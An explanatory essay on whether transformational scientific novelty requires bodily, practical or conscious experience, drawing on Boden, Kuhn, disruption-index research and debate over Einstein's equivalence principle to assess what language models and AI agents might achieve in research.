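# Does transformational novelty require experience, and what does the answer imply for automating research?

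## What do "transformational novelty" and "experience" mean?

An idea has transformational novelty if it changes the basic assumptions of a field, so that people can think of things those assumptions had ruled out. The term comes from Margaret Boden, a British cognitive scientist who studied creativity in people and computers. Some scientists and philosophers believe that only a thinker with experience can have such ideas. They mean different things by experience: a body that moves through the physical world, a history of trial and error, years of work among other researchers, or consciousness. AI systems that learn mostly from text seem to lack at least some of these. On this view, they can extend a science only within its existing basic assumptions.

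Forecasts of what AI will do for science depend on whether that view is right. MIT FutureTech's *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026) collects predictions from the heads of AI companies. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind speaks of a "new Renaissance", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of research in biology and medicine into five to ten. MIT FutureTech points out that these are predictions of revolution rather than steady improvement. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* frames the issue as whether science now needs more than larger and more navigable maps of existing knowledge. If it does, and AI systems lack what is missing, automated research would speed up the work that current ideas allow and then stall until a person supplied new ones. If nothing is missing, this limit does not exist, though others, such as slow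 experiments, might.

### Boden's three kinds of novelty

In *Computer Models of Creativity*, Boden (2009) defines creativity as the ability to generate ideas that are novel and valuable, and distinguishes three ways of doing it.

Combinational novelty joins familiar ideas that people had not connected before. Boden's scientific example is William Harvey's description of the heart as a pump.

Exploratory novelty comes from searching within a conceptual space, the set of ideas that a field's current assumptions and rules allow. Most of those rules are implicit, much as English grammar is for its speakers. BACON, a family of computer programs that Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and colleagues developed from the mid-1970s, is an example of exploration with explicit rules. The programs searched measurements from past scientists' notebooks for mathematical relationships. They tried a constant or a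 straight line first, then a ratio or a product if neither fit. They recovered Boyle's law, Ohm's law and Kepler's third law of planetary motion.

Transformational novelty changes the space itself by altering or dropping one of the rules that define it. For example, if every organic molecule is basically a string of carbon atoms, benzene cannot be a ring. To propose that it is one, Friedrich Kekulé had to replace the constraint "open curve" with "closed curve". This change opened up aromatic chemistry, which chemists then spent many years exploring.

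In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, Boden compares exploration and transformation to driving with a road map. Exploring is like turning off the motorway onto a lane that was already on the map. Small changes of style are like roof extensions on village cottages, which leave the map largely unchanged, while a transformation is like re-routing the motorway.

The BACON case also shows that the kind of novelty depends on where the thinker started. Boden counts the programs as exploratory because their programmers had already told them to look for mathematical patterns. For Galileo and the scientists who followed, the great step was to ask whether mathematics describes physical events at all. So the same law can come from transformation in one case and exploration in another. Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, hold that an observer can tell from the output alone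 which kind of creativity produced it. That seems wrong for Kepler's third law, which is the same whoever finds it.

The line between exploring and transforming is also blurry. Even a trivial change of rule makes something possible that was not possible before, and Boden accepts that someone has to judge whether a given change is superficial or fundamental. Researchers have proposed formal definitions and measures for this, with mixed success. The computer scientist Geraint Wiggins goes further and treats transformation as exploration one level up, a search through possible sets of rules. Boden replies that only exploration leaves all the initial rules in place. If Wiggins is right, a machine that searches well might transform a field by searching among rules, provided it can tell good rules from bad ones.

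Transformations are also rare. Boden thinks that the vast majority of what creative scientists do is exploratory, and that even Crick and Watson spent most of their time exploring spaces that a few transformational moments had opened. An AI system limited to exploration could therefore do most scientific work, and people might not notice this limit for a long time.

Boden also distinguishes ideas that are new to the thinker from ideas that are new in history, a distinction that applies to all three kinds. She imagines a twelve-year-old who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Shakespeare had the idea first, but the girl's achievement is real. BACON's discoveries were mostly of this sort. Society gains from ideas that are new in history, but novelty to the thinker is better evidence of what a kind of mind can do, as long as the thinker has not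 seen the answer. An AI system that proposes a ring for benzene today has shown very little, because its training text contains that answer many times.

In *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation*, Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025) sorted existing methods by Boden's scheme. They placed most at the combinational or exploratory level and called transformational creativity "still elusive". They assigned the levels largely from how each method works and describe the assignments as tendencies, so their verdict is more an informed expectation than a measurement.

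### Normal science and revolutions

Boden's scheme is about ideas, while the best-known account of how whole fields change comes from Thomas Kuhn, a physicist who became a historian and philosopher of science. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn (1962) argued that scientists spend most of their time on "normal science", which "does not aim at novelties of fact or theory". They solve puzzles under a paradigm, an admired achievement such as Newton's mechanics that supplies the problems, the methods and the standard for a good solution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* likens this to doing a crossword, where the solver expects an answer to exist and to be within reach. Some results, which Kuhn calls anomalies, conflict with what the paradigm leads scientists to expect. Scientists ignore them or explain them away while they can. When troublesome anomalies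 accumulate, scientists lose confidence in the paradigm and the field enters a crisis. If a rival paradigm then replaces the old one, Kuhn calls the change a scientific revolution.

Kuhn's account of the discovery of oxygen shows how little raw observations determine the conclusions scientists draw from them. In 1774 Joseph Priestley collected the gas given off by heated red oxide of mercury and took it for nitrous oxide. A year later he decided it was common air with less than its usual share of phlogiston, the substance chemists then thought burning things released. Antoine Lavoisier studied the same gas and by 1777 had concluded that it was a distinct substance, one of the two main constituents of the atmosphere. His theory of combustion reorganised chemistry, but Priestley never accepted it.

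Kuhn also thought that research under a paradigm is an unusually effective way to change the paradigm, because precise expectations make violations easy to notice. Automating the routine work could therefore turn up anomalies faster than before, which complicates the forecast of a stall. Research would stall only if AI systems were also bad at finding the new ideas that make sense of the anomalies, and human scientists were too slow to find those ideas themselves.

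### Four senses of experience

Bodily experience is sensing and acting in the physical world with a body. In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that Einstein reached the axioms of general relativity through thought experiments tied to physical sensation, most famously one about a person in an elevator. He argues that a system without such grounding, such as a language model, can derive consequences from axioms but cannot come up with the axioms themselves.

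Experience of consequences means trying actions and learning from what happens, whether in a laboratory or in software. David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading reinforcement learning researchers, contend in passages quoted in *[Notes] Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that "incredible new capabilities" will arise once AI systems learn from long streams of their own actions and observations.

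Practitioner experience is the know-how and judgement that people gain by working among other researchers. Kuhn held that students of mechanics learn what "force" and "mass" mean more from working on problems than from definitions. He describes an investigator who asked a distinguished physicist and an eminent chemist whether a single atom of helium is a molecule. The chemist said yes, because helium behaves like one in the kinetic theory of gases, while the physicist said no, because it shows no molecular spectrum. Both answered without hesitation, because each had learned the answer through training in their own field.

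A thinker has conscious experience if there is something it is like to be that thinker. Boden reports a common objection that machines cannot be creative because they are not conscious and have no desires or values, so they cannot appreciate or judge what they produce. The objection is to calling the machine creative, so it could hold even if the machine's theories were as good as Einstein's.

Writers often conflate these senses. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) is more careful than most, since it lists the lack of embodied access to the world separately from the lack of conscious states. But it also contrasts language models with "lived experience", a phrase that could cover all four senses.

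Something can have one of the four kinds of experience without having the others. Boden mentions an early evolutionary program, by the computer scientist Danny Hillis, that arrived at a method for sorting numbers into order. Programs of this type make random changes to their own rules, test the results and breed from the best, so they clearly have experience of consequences. But the sorting program had no body and no colleagues, and hardly anyone would suppose that it was conscious. Nearly every human being has a body and a conscious life, but very few have the practitioner experience of a physicist.

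A second case from Boden is closer to borderline. A team at the University of Sussex used the same evolutionary method to design oscillators, circuits that produce a regularly repeating signal, but ran the trials on real hardware instead of in a simulation. To their surprise, the winning circuit worked as a primitive radio receiver, picking up the background signal from a nearby computer monitor and modifying it. Its behaviour depended on how close the monitor was, the order in which the switches had been set, and a soldering iron that happened to be plugged in nearby. No programmer would have thought to include the soldering iron in a simulation. The circuit had nothing like an animal's body, but it gained something from contact with the physical world that trial and error in software would have missed. Boden accepts that the result was an accident and doubts that anyone could confidently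 set out to repeat it.

### Who must have had the experience, and when?

"Discovery requires experience" can also be a stronger or a weaker claim. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024), distinguishes two versions of the related thesis that thinking requires sensing. Aristotle's remark that the soul never thinks without an image suggests the stronger version, that a thinker needs sensory capacities, or something like them, at the time of thinking. Aquinas and Hume seem to require only that the thinker was once able to sense, so someone who has gone blind could still think about colours because they used to see. Chalmers rejects both versions as claims about every possible thinker, because we can coherently imagine a system that has never sensed anything but proves that there are infinitely many primes.

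The same division applies to discovery, and to all four senses of experience. The strongest claim, the demand for present experience, is that the thinker must have the experience while having the idea. A weaker claim, the demand for past experience, is that the thinker must have had it while learning. A theorist who last used laboratory equipment as a student would meet this demand. The weakest claim, the demand for inherited experience, is that somebody must have had the experience and recorded it in a form the thinker can learn from.

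Texts written by people already meet the demand for inherited experience. They describe what the writers saw and handled, what went wrong in experiments and how people reasoned about it. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* describes language models as having absorbed patterns of human abduction (proposing a hypothesis that would explain a surprising fact) "as expressed in writing". So a critic of text-trained AI can either defend a demand for past or present experience or show that the written record leaves out something essential.

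Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, take the second option. They draw on a 2014 study in which gravitational-wave physicists explained why they ignored a "fringe science" paper. The physicists relied largely on tacit knowledge, built up in mostly spoken discussion within closed groups of experts, and Collins and Thorne argue that language models "cannot or do not currently" access such discussion. Recordings of meetings might supply much of what is missing if models only lack access at present, but they will not help if models cannot have it at all. Cosmos Institute's *Can AI Make Scientific Breakthroughs?* quotes an earlier remark by Harry Collins that all knowledge rests partly on tacit rules "which may be impossible to formulate in principle", and adds that many scholars agree but that the point is not settled. The physicists were using their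 tacit knowledge to decide what to ignore, and a community's sense of what to ignore can shut out transformational ideas as well as bad ones.

### How language models learn

A language model starts as a predictor of text. It handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token given everything before it. Franceschelli and Musolesi give the standard formula, in which the probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps:

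p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Here x₁ is the first token, and the bar means "given". Training adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, to make the tokens that actually came next in the training text more probable. The text comes from sources such as web pages, digitised books and Wikipedia, so at this stage the model has only inherited experience. To write, the model draws a token from its predicted probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. "Pump" is a likely continuation of "the heart is a" because Harvey's analogy became ordinary English long ago.

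Developers then usually apply reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely when they earn a reward. The model writes an answer, and the reward depends on what human raters think of it or on a check for some other property, such as correctness. The model's own attempts have consequences that change it, so it gains some first-hand past experience of consequences, even if they are often only a score.

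Many systems now also work as agents. The model writes an action as computer code, a program runs the code, and the result is added to the model's input before the next action. An agent can write software, test it and repair it if the test fails. It therefore has experience of the consequences of its actions during the task, usually without any change to the model's parameters. Some agents control robots, and some models take in images and sound, so "trained on text" is only a rough description of many current systems.

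These later stages have already made some older objections outdated. In July 2024, the philosopher Louise Röska-Hardy wrote in *Are Large Language Models More or Less Creative than Humans?* that language models work only when a user prompts them, cannot tell which of their ideas are of value, and "lack the impetus to create". An agent that tests its own code and discards what fails does some of that evaluation, at least where a test exists. Franceschelli and Musolesi took agents into account in 2026 and still concluded that such systems cannot approach transformational creativity, because each action is a sample from a probabilistic model of human language. But they allow an exception where later training has pushed a model to diverge from what it learned from people. Reinforcement learning can do that, so their argument depends on the assumption that it has not pushed models very far.

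## How can one tell whether an idea has transformed a field?

Whether AI systems can have transformational ideas is hard to settle without a way to recognise such ideas. Boden leaves recognising them to human judgement. Other researchers have tried to make that judgement more exact by modelling how a field's assumptions support each other or by counting citations after an idea appears.

### Counting what depends on an assumption

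*Transformational Creativity in Science* (Schapiro, Black and Varshney, 2025) represents a conceptual space as a graph, a set of nodes with arrows between them. Each node is a constraint on what counts as an acceptable idea in the field. An arrow runs from node u to node v if u depends on v, meaning that nothing can satisfy u without also satisfying v. The arrows never form a loop, so no constraint depends on itself.

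Nodes with no outgoing arrows are axioms, which the field assumes without deriving them. All other nodes are rules, and each depends on at least one axiom. A new idea makes sense in the field only if it satisfies the constraints that support it, so the axioms limit everything researchers can derive.

Schapiro and colleagues define the transformative potential of a node as the number of other nodes that depend on it, directly or through a chain of arrows. If researchers change the node, they may have to revise all of those other nodes.

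Their astronomy example starts with the Earth-centred system of Ptolemy. In this system each planet moves on a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre travels along a larger circle, the deferent. Schapiro and colleagues use four nodes:

| Node | What it depends on | How many nodes depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| The Earth is stationary and central (axiom) | Nothing | 2 |
| Heavenly motion is uniform and circular (axiom) | Nothing | 2 |
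| The epicycle–deferent model | Both axioms | 1 |
| Predictions of planetary positions | The model, and so both axioms | 0 |

An astronomer who corrects a prediction changes nothing else. One who adds another epicycle changes the model and has to recalculate the predictions. Putting the Sun at the centre, or making the orbits ellipses, removes one of the model's foundations, so astronomers need a new model as well as new predictions. The new graph also has a node for the Earth's daily rotation, which could not have appeared in the old one, where the Earth was stationary.

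Schapiro and colleagues show together two changes of axiom that happened decades apart. Copernicus put the Sun near the centre in 1543 but kept circular motion, and Kepler introduced elliptical orbits in 1609. By Schapiro and colleagues' count, the two replaced axioms had the same transformative potential.

They also prove that the node with the highest potential in any such graph is always an axiom, as long as the graph contains at least one rule. Any rule depends on some other node. Everything that depends on the rule also depends on that node, and so does the rule itself, so the node has at least one more dependent than the rule. No rule can therefore have the highest potential. Some axioms can still rank below some rules, since an axiom that supports nothing has a potential of zero.

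The count has two weaknesses as a test. It depends on how finely someone divides the field. Splitting the predictions into one node for each of the five planets Ptolemy knew would raise each axiom's count from 2 to 6 without any change in astronomy. The count also doesn't measure whether the new axiom is any good. Putting Mars at the centre of the universe would replace the same axiom as putting the Sun there, so the count would be the same. Schapiro and colleagues offer the theory to explain why past changes mattered so much, and they think it suits formal fields such as mathematics best.

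### Searching among rules

An earlier formal account, *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems* (Wiggins, 2006), does include value. It starts from a universe of all possible ideas and gives a creative system three sets of rules. R determines which ideas belong to the conceptual space, T determines how the system gets from one idea to the next, and E determines which ideas are valuable. If an expert organist and a beginner both harmonise a tune in the style of Bach, they have the same R because the style is the same, but the expert has a much better T.

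Exploring means applying T repeatedly and keeping the ideas that satisfy E. Transforming means changing R or T. Kekulé changed R when he allowed rings of carbon atoms. E stayed the same, because chemists still judged a theory by whether it explained the data. A system that searches among sets of rules keeps a new set if it makes available at least one new idea that satisfies E.

Wiggins points out that this condition is easy to meet. A change to R might add only one idea to the space, while an idea that was already there might be much harder to find and much more important. He concludes that the boundary between exploration and transformation is "ill-defined". The graph theory helps with part of this problem, because a change that adds one idea and affects nothing else would have very low transformative potential.

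Wiggins also describes how a transformation can begin by accident. A thinker's search may produce an idea that breaks the rules of the space, and if people value the idea, they can change the rules to admit it. But he thinks a creator has to be "in some sense aware" of the rules to transform them on purpose. For a computer program, this might only require having the rules in a form it can read and edit.

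Language models can already change the rules of a problem in a simple way. In *Universe of Thoughts*, Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani (2025) instructed a model to keep a task's requirements fixed, propose changes to its other assumptions and then solve the task under the new assumptions. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, this worked better than the other methods they compared on two loosely constrained design problems, one about traffic on a one-lane bridge and one about electricity prices. When they used a different model to generate scientific hypotheses, a method that kept the rules fixed did best. The rule-changing method sometimes found a meaningful change but failed to work its consequences into the final hypothesis. These experiments show that a program can search among rules, but finding a new traffic policy for one bridge does not transform a field.

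### Was Kekulé only stuck?

Luke and Cronin object in *Transformation Is All You Need* (2026) that Kekulé may have had no rule to break. On their account, people have limited working memory and get stuck among ideas close to the ones they already have. They get unstuck by reorganising the search so that distant ideas become easier to reach. On this view, a ring was always a valid idea for Kekulé, but it was so unusual that he was unlikely to think of it.

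In this model, each possible idea has some probability of being the thinker's next, given the ideas found so far. Transformation changes those probabilities. This happens all the time in ordinary life, such as when a golf teacher tells a pupil to hold the club as if it were a bird.

Whether Kekulé explored the space of molecular structures or transformed it depends on how we describe that space. If "carbon atoms form open chains" is one of its rules, the ring lies outside the space and he transformed it. If the space contains every possible molecule and the ring was just very improbable, he explored a remote part of it. Chemists would have observed the same thing under either description.

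The objection seems right about individual thinkers, since nobody can check whether the probability of Kekulé having an idea was zero or one in a million. It is weaker for fields, because they record many of their assumptions in textbooks and papers. Historians can check whether chemists' published theories allowed ring-shaped molecules before and after Kekulé.

Luke and Cronin accept that computers may not share the human limits that make reorganising necessary. A system that searches a very large space might reach an idea like the benzene ring without anything like a human change of perspective. If that idea then changed what chemists assume, it would still have transformed the field. Evidence of transformation should therefore come from what happened to the field, not from how the idea felt or how the thinker found it.

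### What citations can show

Citations are one record of what happened to a field. The best-known measure is the disruption index, which is meant to show whether later researchers cite a paper instead of the older work it drew on. Chen, Bornmann and Bu (2025), in *Dynamic disruption index across citation and cited references windows*, give a formula that amounts to this:

D = (only − both) / (only + both + older)

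Here "only" is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, "both" is the number that cite it and at least one of its references, and "older" is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper. The score runs from −1 to 1, and a high score suggests that the paper has displaced earlier work.

Suppose six later papers cite only the new paper, two cite it along with its references, and twelve cite only the references. Then D = (6 − 2) / (6 + 2 + 12) = 0.2.

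*The Disruption Index Measures Displacement* (Lin, Li and Wu, 2025) reports an average disruption score of only 0.1 for 877 papers that won Nobel Prizes. Watson and Crick's paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.96, and a Human Genome Project paper scores −0.017, although their citation counts are similarly high. Lin and colleagues also used a survey in which 20 scholars named disruptive papers and papers that consolidated earlier work. The disruptive papers scored 0.21 on average, and the consolidating papers scored −0.011.

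They argue that the index mainly measures whether a paper displaces its most-cited reference. Watson and Crick's paper displaced a rival model of DNA with three strands instead of two. But displacement does not always mean that an assumption has changed. Turing's 1937 paper on computable numbers scores 0.71, though it did not refute its most-cited reference, Gödel's paper on incompleteness.

*The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (Larrègue and Gingras, 2026) points out that a paper can score highly with very few citations. If there are only three relevant later papers, and two cite the paper but not its references while the third cites both, the paper scores (2 − 1) / 3 = 0.33, more than three times the Nobel average. In the data they examined, Iraq and Nigeria had the largest shares of papers scoring above zero, at 57.5% and 56%. Larrègue and Gingras suggest that the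 index may reflect referencing habits in small or underfunded research systems, or a preference for local references.

The index can also fail badly when two papers announce the same discovery. Suppose 100 later papers cite both and ignore all older work. Both papers should score 1, but if the second cites the first, all 100 later papers cite the second along with one of its references, and its score falls to −1. Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, found many real cases of this problem. They also shuffled the citation network while preserving each paper's citation and reference counts. Many Nobel papers kept nearly the same rank, which suggests that those counts explain much of the papers' high scores. Kim and colleagues' alternative measure, which compares a paper's position among earlier work with its position among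 later work, was better at identifying Nobel papers.

Even a perfect formula would need time, because later papers have to appear before anyone can count them, and the balance between the three groups keeps shifting. Chen and colleagues checked how soon papers could be given the label, disruptive or consolidating, that they had in the full data. About 50% had it after three years, 70% after five and over 80% after ten. Much of the delay was due to papers that did not yet have the five citations needed for a score. Some important papers take longer. According to *What do we know about the disruption index in scientometrics?* (2023), the score of Sumio Iijima's 1991 paper on carbon nanotubes had not fully settled after 15 years.

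Disruption scores are also difficult to compare across periods. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) shows that longer reference lists and a growing number of papers push scores towards zero. In the example above, 20 more papers that cite only the older work would halve the score to 0.1. AI may also be distorting scores. *AI-assisted writing and the reorganization of scientific knowledge* (2026) reports that papers with more AI-like writing had less disruptive citation patterns in 2021 but more disruptive ones from 2023. The change appeared within individual authors' work, so it may reflect new writing and citing habits more than new ideas.

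### Can anyone test for it in advance?

A test that could be given to a system today would avoid the wait. Franceschelli and Musolesi doubt that a general test is possible, and call testing for transformational creativity "an open, and potentially unsolvable, problem". They discuss superspace extrapolation, in which a system has to extend training examples from a space with n dimensions into one with n + 1. This works for small artificial problems, but in a real science someone would first have to identify the extra dimension, which is already a transformational achievement. They expect that people will only be able to recognise such creativity when it appears, for example if AI agents invent a new programming paradigm or a new non-Euclidean geometry.

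This is a good argument against tests that require someone to invent the transformation first. It is weaker against tests based on history, where past scientists made the transformation and the problem is keeping it out of the model's training text.

Ordinary creativity tests cannot show whether an idea has transformed a field. One popular test asks for ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026) presents a simple algorithm that scored 94.1 on it, while people averaged 78.4 and language models 81.1. Novelty is also the wrong thing to measure. *Towards a Formal Creativity Theory* (Espírito Santo, Wiggins and Cardoso, 2024) argues that it is in general neither necessary nor sufficient for transformation. For example, someone who is learning what defines a musical genre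 may hear a new song that fits their existing idea of it, or may revise that idea after hearing a familiar song again.

### Three checks

Since no single measure is reliable, it makes sense to ask three questions about any candidate:

1. Did an accepted assumption or concept change?
2. Did the change open up new results?
3. Did other researchers build on it?

An idea that transforms a field changes its assumptions, which an important idea need not do. Larrègue and Gingras cite earlier research that found that most breakthroughs answer existing questions and fit the current literature. The Human Genome Project made a great deal of research possible, but mostly by applying what biologists already assumed about DNA. One can check whether an idea changed a field's assumptions by comparing it with what textbooks and review articles said before it appeared.

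Researchers can judge whether a change to their field was worth making by the new results it leads to. Kekulé's ring structure for benzene passes this test because it opened up aromatic chemistry, while a Mars-centred model of the universe would fail. In a formal field like mathematics, researchers may be able to judge within months, since they can quickly work out what follows from a new definition or method.

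It takes longest to find out whether others built on an idea, and this requires reading how later researchers used it as well as counting citations. Researchers have had little time to build on AI results from 2025 and 2026, including the recent mathematical proofs. If few have built on a result so far, that is only weak evidence against its being transformational.

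## Does a scientific leap require a body?

General relativity, which Einstein completed in November 1915, treats gravity as curvature of space and time instead of as a force. Few ideas in physics are clearer cases of transformational novelty. Zahavy uses the history of its discovery to argue that language models cannot make such leaps. His argument has five steps:

1. Einstein did not reach the theory by induction, which generalises from data, because Newton's theory of gravity left almost no error to correct.
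2. He did not reach it by deduction, because deduction only works out what follows from premises, and a theory's axioms are premises.
3. He must therefore have reached the axioms by abduction.
4. His abduction ran on imagined bodily sensation.
5. Language models have no access to bodily sensation, so they cannot make this kind of leap.

The last step also requires that there be no other way to arrive at such axioms. Knowing how one person had an idea doesn't tell us whether someone else could have it another way.

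The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce distinguished these three kinds of inference. Suppose every bean in a bag is white. If you know this and take out a handful, you can deduce that the handful will be white. If you don't know it but keep drawing white beans, you can infer by induction that the rest are white too. If you find white beans on the table beside the bag, you might guess by abduction that they came from it. That guess would explain the beans, but it could be wrong.

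According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, Zahavy accepts that language models can choose among known explanations, as a doctor does when matching symptoms to a disease. He denies that they can do manipulative abduction, the philosopher Lorenzo Magnani's term for forming hypotheses by manipulating things, or mental models of things. The Decoder's example is Archimedes, who is supposed to have discovered the principle of buoyancy when he felt the water rise as he stepped into his bath.

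### Einstein's elevator

Newton's physics uses mass in two ways. A body's inertial mass, mᵢ, determines how hard it is to accelerate, and its gravitational mass, m_g, determines how strongly gravity pulls on it. For a falling body,

mᵢ × a = m_g × g

where a is the body's acceleration and g is the strength of gravity. If the two masses are equal, they cancel and a = g. A lead ball and a wooden ball therefore fall together if there is no air. Newton confirmed with pendulums that the masses are equal to about one part in a thousand, and Loránd Eötvös later reached about one part in a billion. But Newton's theory gives no reason why they should be equal.

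In 1907 Einstein imagined someone falling from the roof of a house. If this person lets go of a tool, it falls alongside them and seems to float, so they could regard themselves as at rest, with no gravity around them. Galileo Unbound's *The Light in Einstein's Elevator* describes a later version in which the observer is inside a closed chest. Most retellings use an elevator.

Imagine that the elevator is in deep space and a cable accelerates it upwards at 9.8 metres per second squared, the strength of gravity on Earth. The passenger feels the floor press against their feet, just as it would on Earth. If they release two balls, no force acts on either, and the floor rises to meet both at the same moment. The balls therefore seem to fall at the same rate, whatever they are made of. The passenger cannot tell from any experiment with falling balls whether the elevator is accelerating through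 space or standing on the Earth.

Einstein proposed that no other experiment would let the passenger distinguish acceleration from gravity either, as long as the elevator is small enough for gravity to be practically uniform inside it. This is the equivalence principle, and it applies to light as well as to falling balls. A flash of light takes about 10⁻⁸ seconds to cross an accelerating elevator three metres wide. In that time the acceleration carries the floor an extra ½ × 9.8 × (10⁻⁸)² ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ metres upwards, so the light hits the far wall lower by that amount. If the passenger cannot tell acceleration from gravity, then gravity must bend light by the same amount in an elevator standing on the Earth.

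### Was there really no error to correct?

Zahavy is right that astronomical data gave physicists little reason to abandon Newton. The one known anomaly was a small shift in Mercury's orbit, which some astronomers attributed to an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan. A system that only tried to reduce its prediction errors might well have added the planet and stopped there.

But bad predictions are only one sign that something is wrong with a theory. In Newton's theory, gravity acts instantly at any distance, while Einstein's 1905 special theory of relativity does not allow any influence to travel faster than light. Zahavy accepts that an AI system could find a contradiction like this, much as it might find a bug in a program, but he points out that finding an error is different from fixing it. Still, Einstein had a definite problem to solve, and he had a striking clue in the unexplained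 equality of inertial and gravitational mass.

*Einstein's Pathway to the Equivalence Principle 1905-1907* (Weinstein, 2012) describes how Einstein first tried the most natural approach, extending special relativity to cover gravity. The results did not fit Galileo's law that all bodies fall at the same rate. Einstein came to suspect that this law was the key to a deeper understanding, and then imagined a falling observer. So the surprising fact that his abduction explained was a well-tested experimental law that any physicist could have read about.

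Observations also mattered more at the end of Einstein's work on general relativity than at the beginning. In 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann published a draft theory with the wrong equations. By summer 1915 Einstein knew that the draft did not account for Mercury's orbit, and on 18 November he announced that his revised equations did.

Zahavy considers a more sophisticated version of induction, in which Einstein sought the simplest theory that covered both inertia and gravity. He replies that general relativity only looks simple in retrospect, and that Einstein had to work through years of complicated, incorrect equations to reach it. This is a good objection to a search that accepts only immediate improvements, but a much weaker one to a search that keeps unpromising candidates and returns to them later.

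The second step is also less secure than it looks. An independent axiom cannot be derived from the other axioms of its theory, but it may follow from a different theory. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026) reports a reply to Zahavy by Yong Zheng-Xin, who points to Richard Feynman's later derivation of general relativity. Feynman started from special relativity and quantum field theory, assumed that a massless particle called the graviton carries gravity, and reached Einstein's equations largely by deduction. He already knew the answer, and quantum field theory did not exist in 1907. His route also relied on assumptions that someone had to propose. But it shows that a thinker can reach the theory without starting from a falling observer.

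Zahavy grants that current systems could in theory have tested which of Einstein and Grossmann's assumptions to drop, and so found the mistake that delayed them. Wiggins regards such a search among rules as a form of transformation. But Zahavy doubts that a language model could have come up with the equivalence principle as one of those assumptions.

### Did Einstein need the sensation?

There is good evidence that Einstein's thinking relied on more than words. Zahavy quotes his remark, from a letter to the mathematician Jacques Hadamard, that words "do not seem to play any role in my mechanism of thought". In the same letter, Einstein described the elements of his thought as visual and sometimes muscular. According to Zahavy, Einstein concluded that acceleration and gravity were the same phenomenon because the imagined sensation of acceleration was indistinguishable from the remembered sensation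 of gravity.

John Norton, a historian and philosopher of physics, has long defended a different view of thought experiments. He holds that they are ordinary arguments presented through vivid but inessential details, and that anything they establish could be established by the argument alone. The elevator can be written out this way:

1. Near the Earth, all bodies fall with the same acceleration, whatever they are made of.
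2. In an accelerating elevator, all released bodies approach the floor with the same acceleration, whatever they are made of.
3. So no experiment with falling bodies can distinguish the two situations.
4. Suppose that no other experiment can distinguish them either.
5. Then whatever happens in the accelerating elevator, such as the bending of light, also happens under gravity.

None of these lines mentions a feeling. The leap is in line 4, which extends a fact about falling bodies to all of physics. A sensation could have suggested this step but could hardly have supported it, because the light bends by less than a third of the width of a proton, and nobody has felt anything that small.

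This reconstruction does not show how Einstein thought, since people often reach a conclusion in one way and justify it in another. But if his conclusion can be justified without sensation, a different thinker might also be able to find it without sensation, for instance by noticing that lines 1 and 2 match and asking how far the match extends.

The sensation may also have depended on what Einstein already knew. In everyday life, stones fall faster than feathers. The lesson that all objects fall at the same rate came from experiments and physics textbooks, and Einstein had to build it into the imagined scene before he could learn anything from it. Physical intuition is often unreliable. Davis, Marcus and colleagues (2021), in *Physics Engines as Cognitive Models of Intuitive Physical Reasoning*, list many simple physical problems that people get wrong despite their bodily experience, including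 the path of an object released from circular motion.

Davis and colleagues also doubt that people usually solve physical problems by simulating them mentally. If an airline loses your locked suitcase and it turns up three days later in another city, you know that the shirt you packed is still inside. You could not have simulated the journey, because you don't know what happened, so you used a general rule about closed containers. They conclude that simulation is at most a small part of human physical reasoning.

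Visualising does help with some problems. Davis and colleagues describe an experiment in which people were told that a wide glass and a narrow glass were filled to the same height, and were asked which must be tilted further before it pours. Of 20 people who answered without visualising the glasses, 19 were wrong, but people who imagined tilting them did much better. So Zahavy could be right that Einstein's imagery helped him, even if most physical reasoning does not depend on imagery.

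Imagining something can teach a person something new even if all the information was already in their head. In *Learning by thinking in natural and artificial minds*, the psychologist Tania Lombrozo argues that this is possible because thinking can put information into a form that makes new conclusions easy to reach. For example, it is easier to tell whether a number is even after converting it from Roman to Arabic numerals. Simulation, explanation, analogy and step-by-step reasoning are all ways of doing this. In one of Lombrozo's examples, GPT-4 first answered that 420 is not 60% of 700, then worked through the calculation and corrected its answer without outside help.

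On Lombrozo's account, the body could still matter as a source of information. Someone who has ridden in elevators knows things about acceleration that they may never have put into words, and simulation could make that knowledge available for reasoning. A defender of Zahavy would have to name some knowledge of this kind that reaching the equivalence principle requires and that physics texts leave out. The texts contain all the facts in the reconstructed argument.

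### How much of the theory came from the elevator?

Einstein told an appealing story in which a few simple principles and thought experiments guided him to general relativity. According to Norton, this story leaves out nearly all the complications and false steps, and the principles could not have led him to the final theory by themselves. The equivalence principle was in tension with Einstein's 1912 theory of gravity, and Norton says the 1913 draft "flatly contradicted" it. Einstein instead reached the equations of both theories through the conservation of energy and momentum.

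Physicists have also disagreed about whether the elevator contains gravity at all. Zahavy says that Einstein took the field in the accelerating elevator to be a genuine gravitational field. Norton (1985), in *Einstein's Principle of Equivalence*, reports that the physicists Arthur Eddington and John Synge objected. They argued that in the finished theory, a true gravitational field is present only where spacetime is curved, and an observer cannot create or remove curvature by accelerating. By this standard, the deep-space elevator contains no gravitational field, even though the passenger feels heavy.

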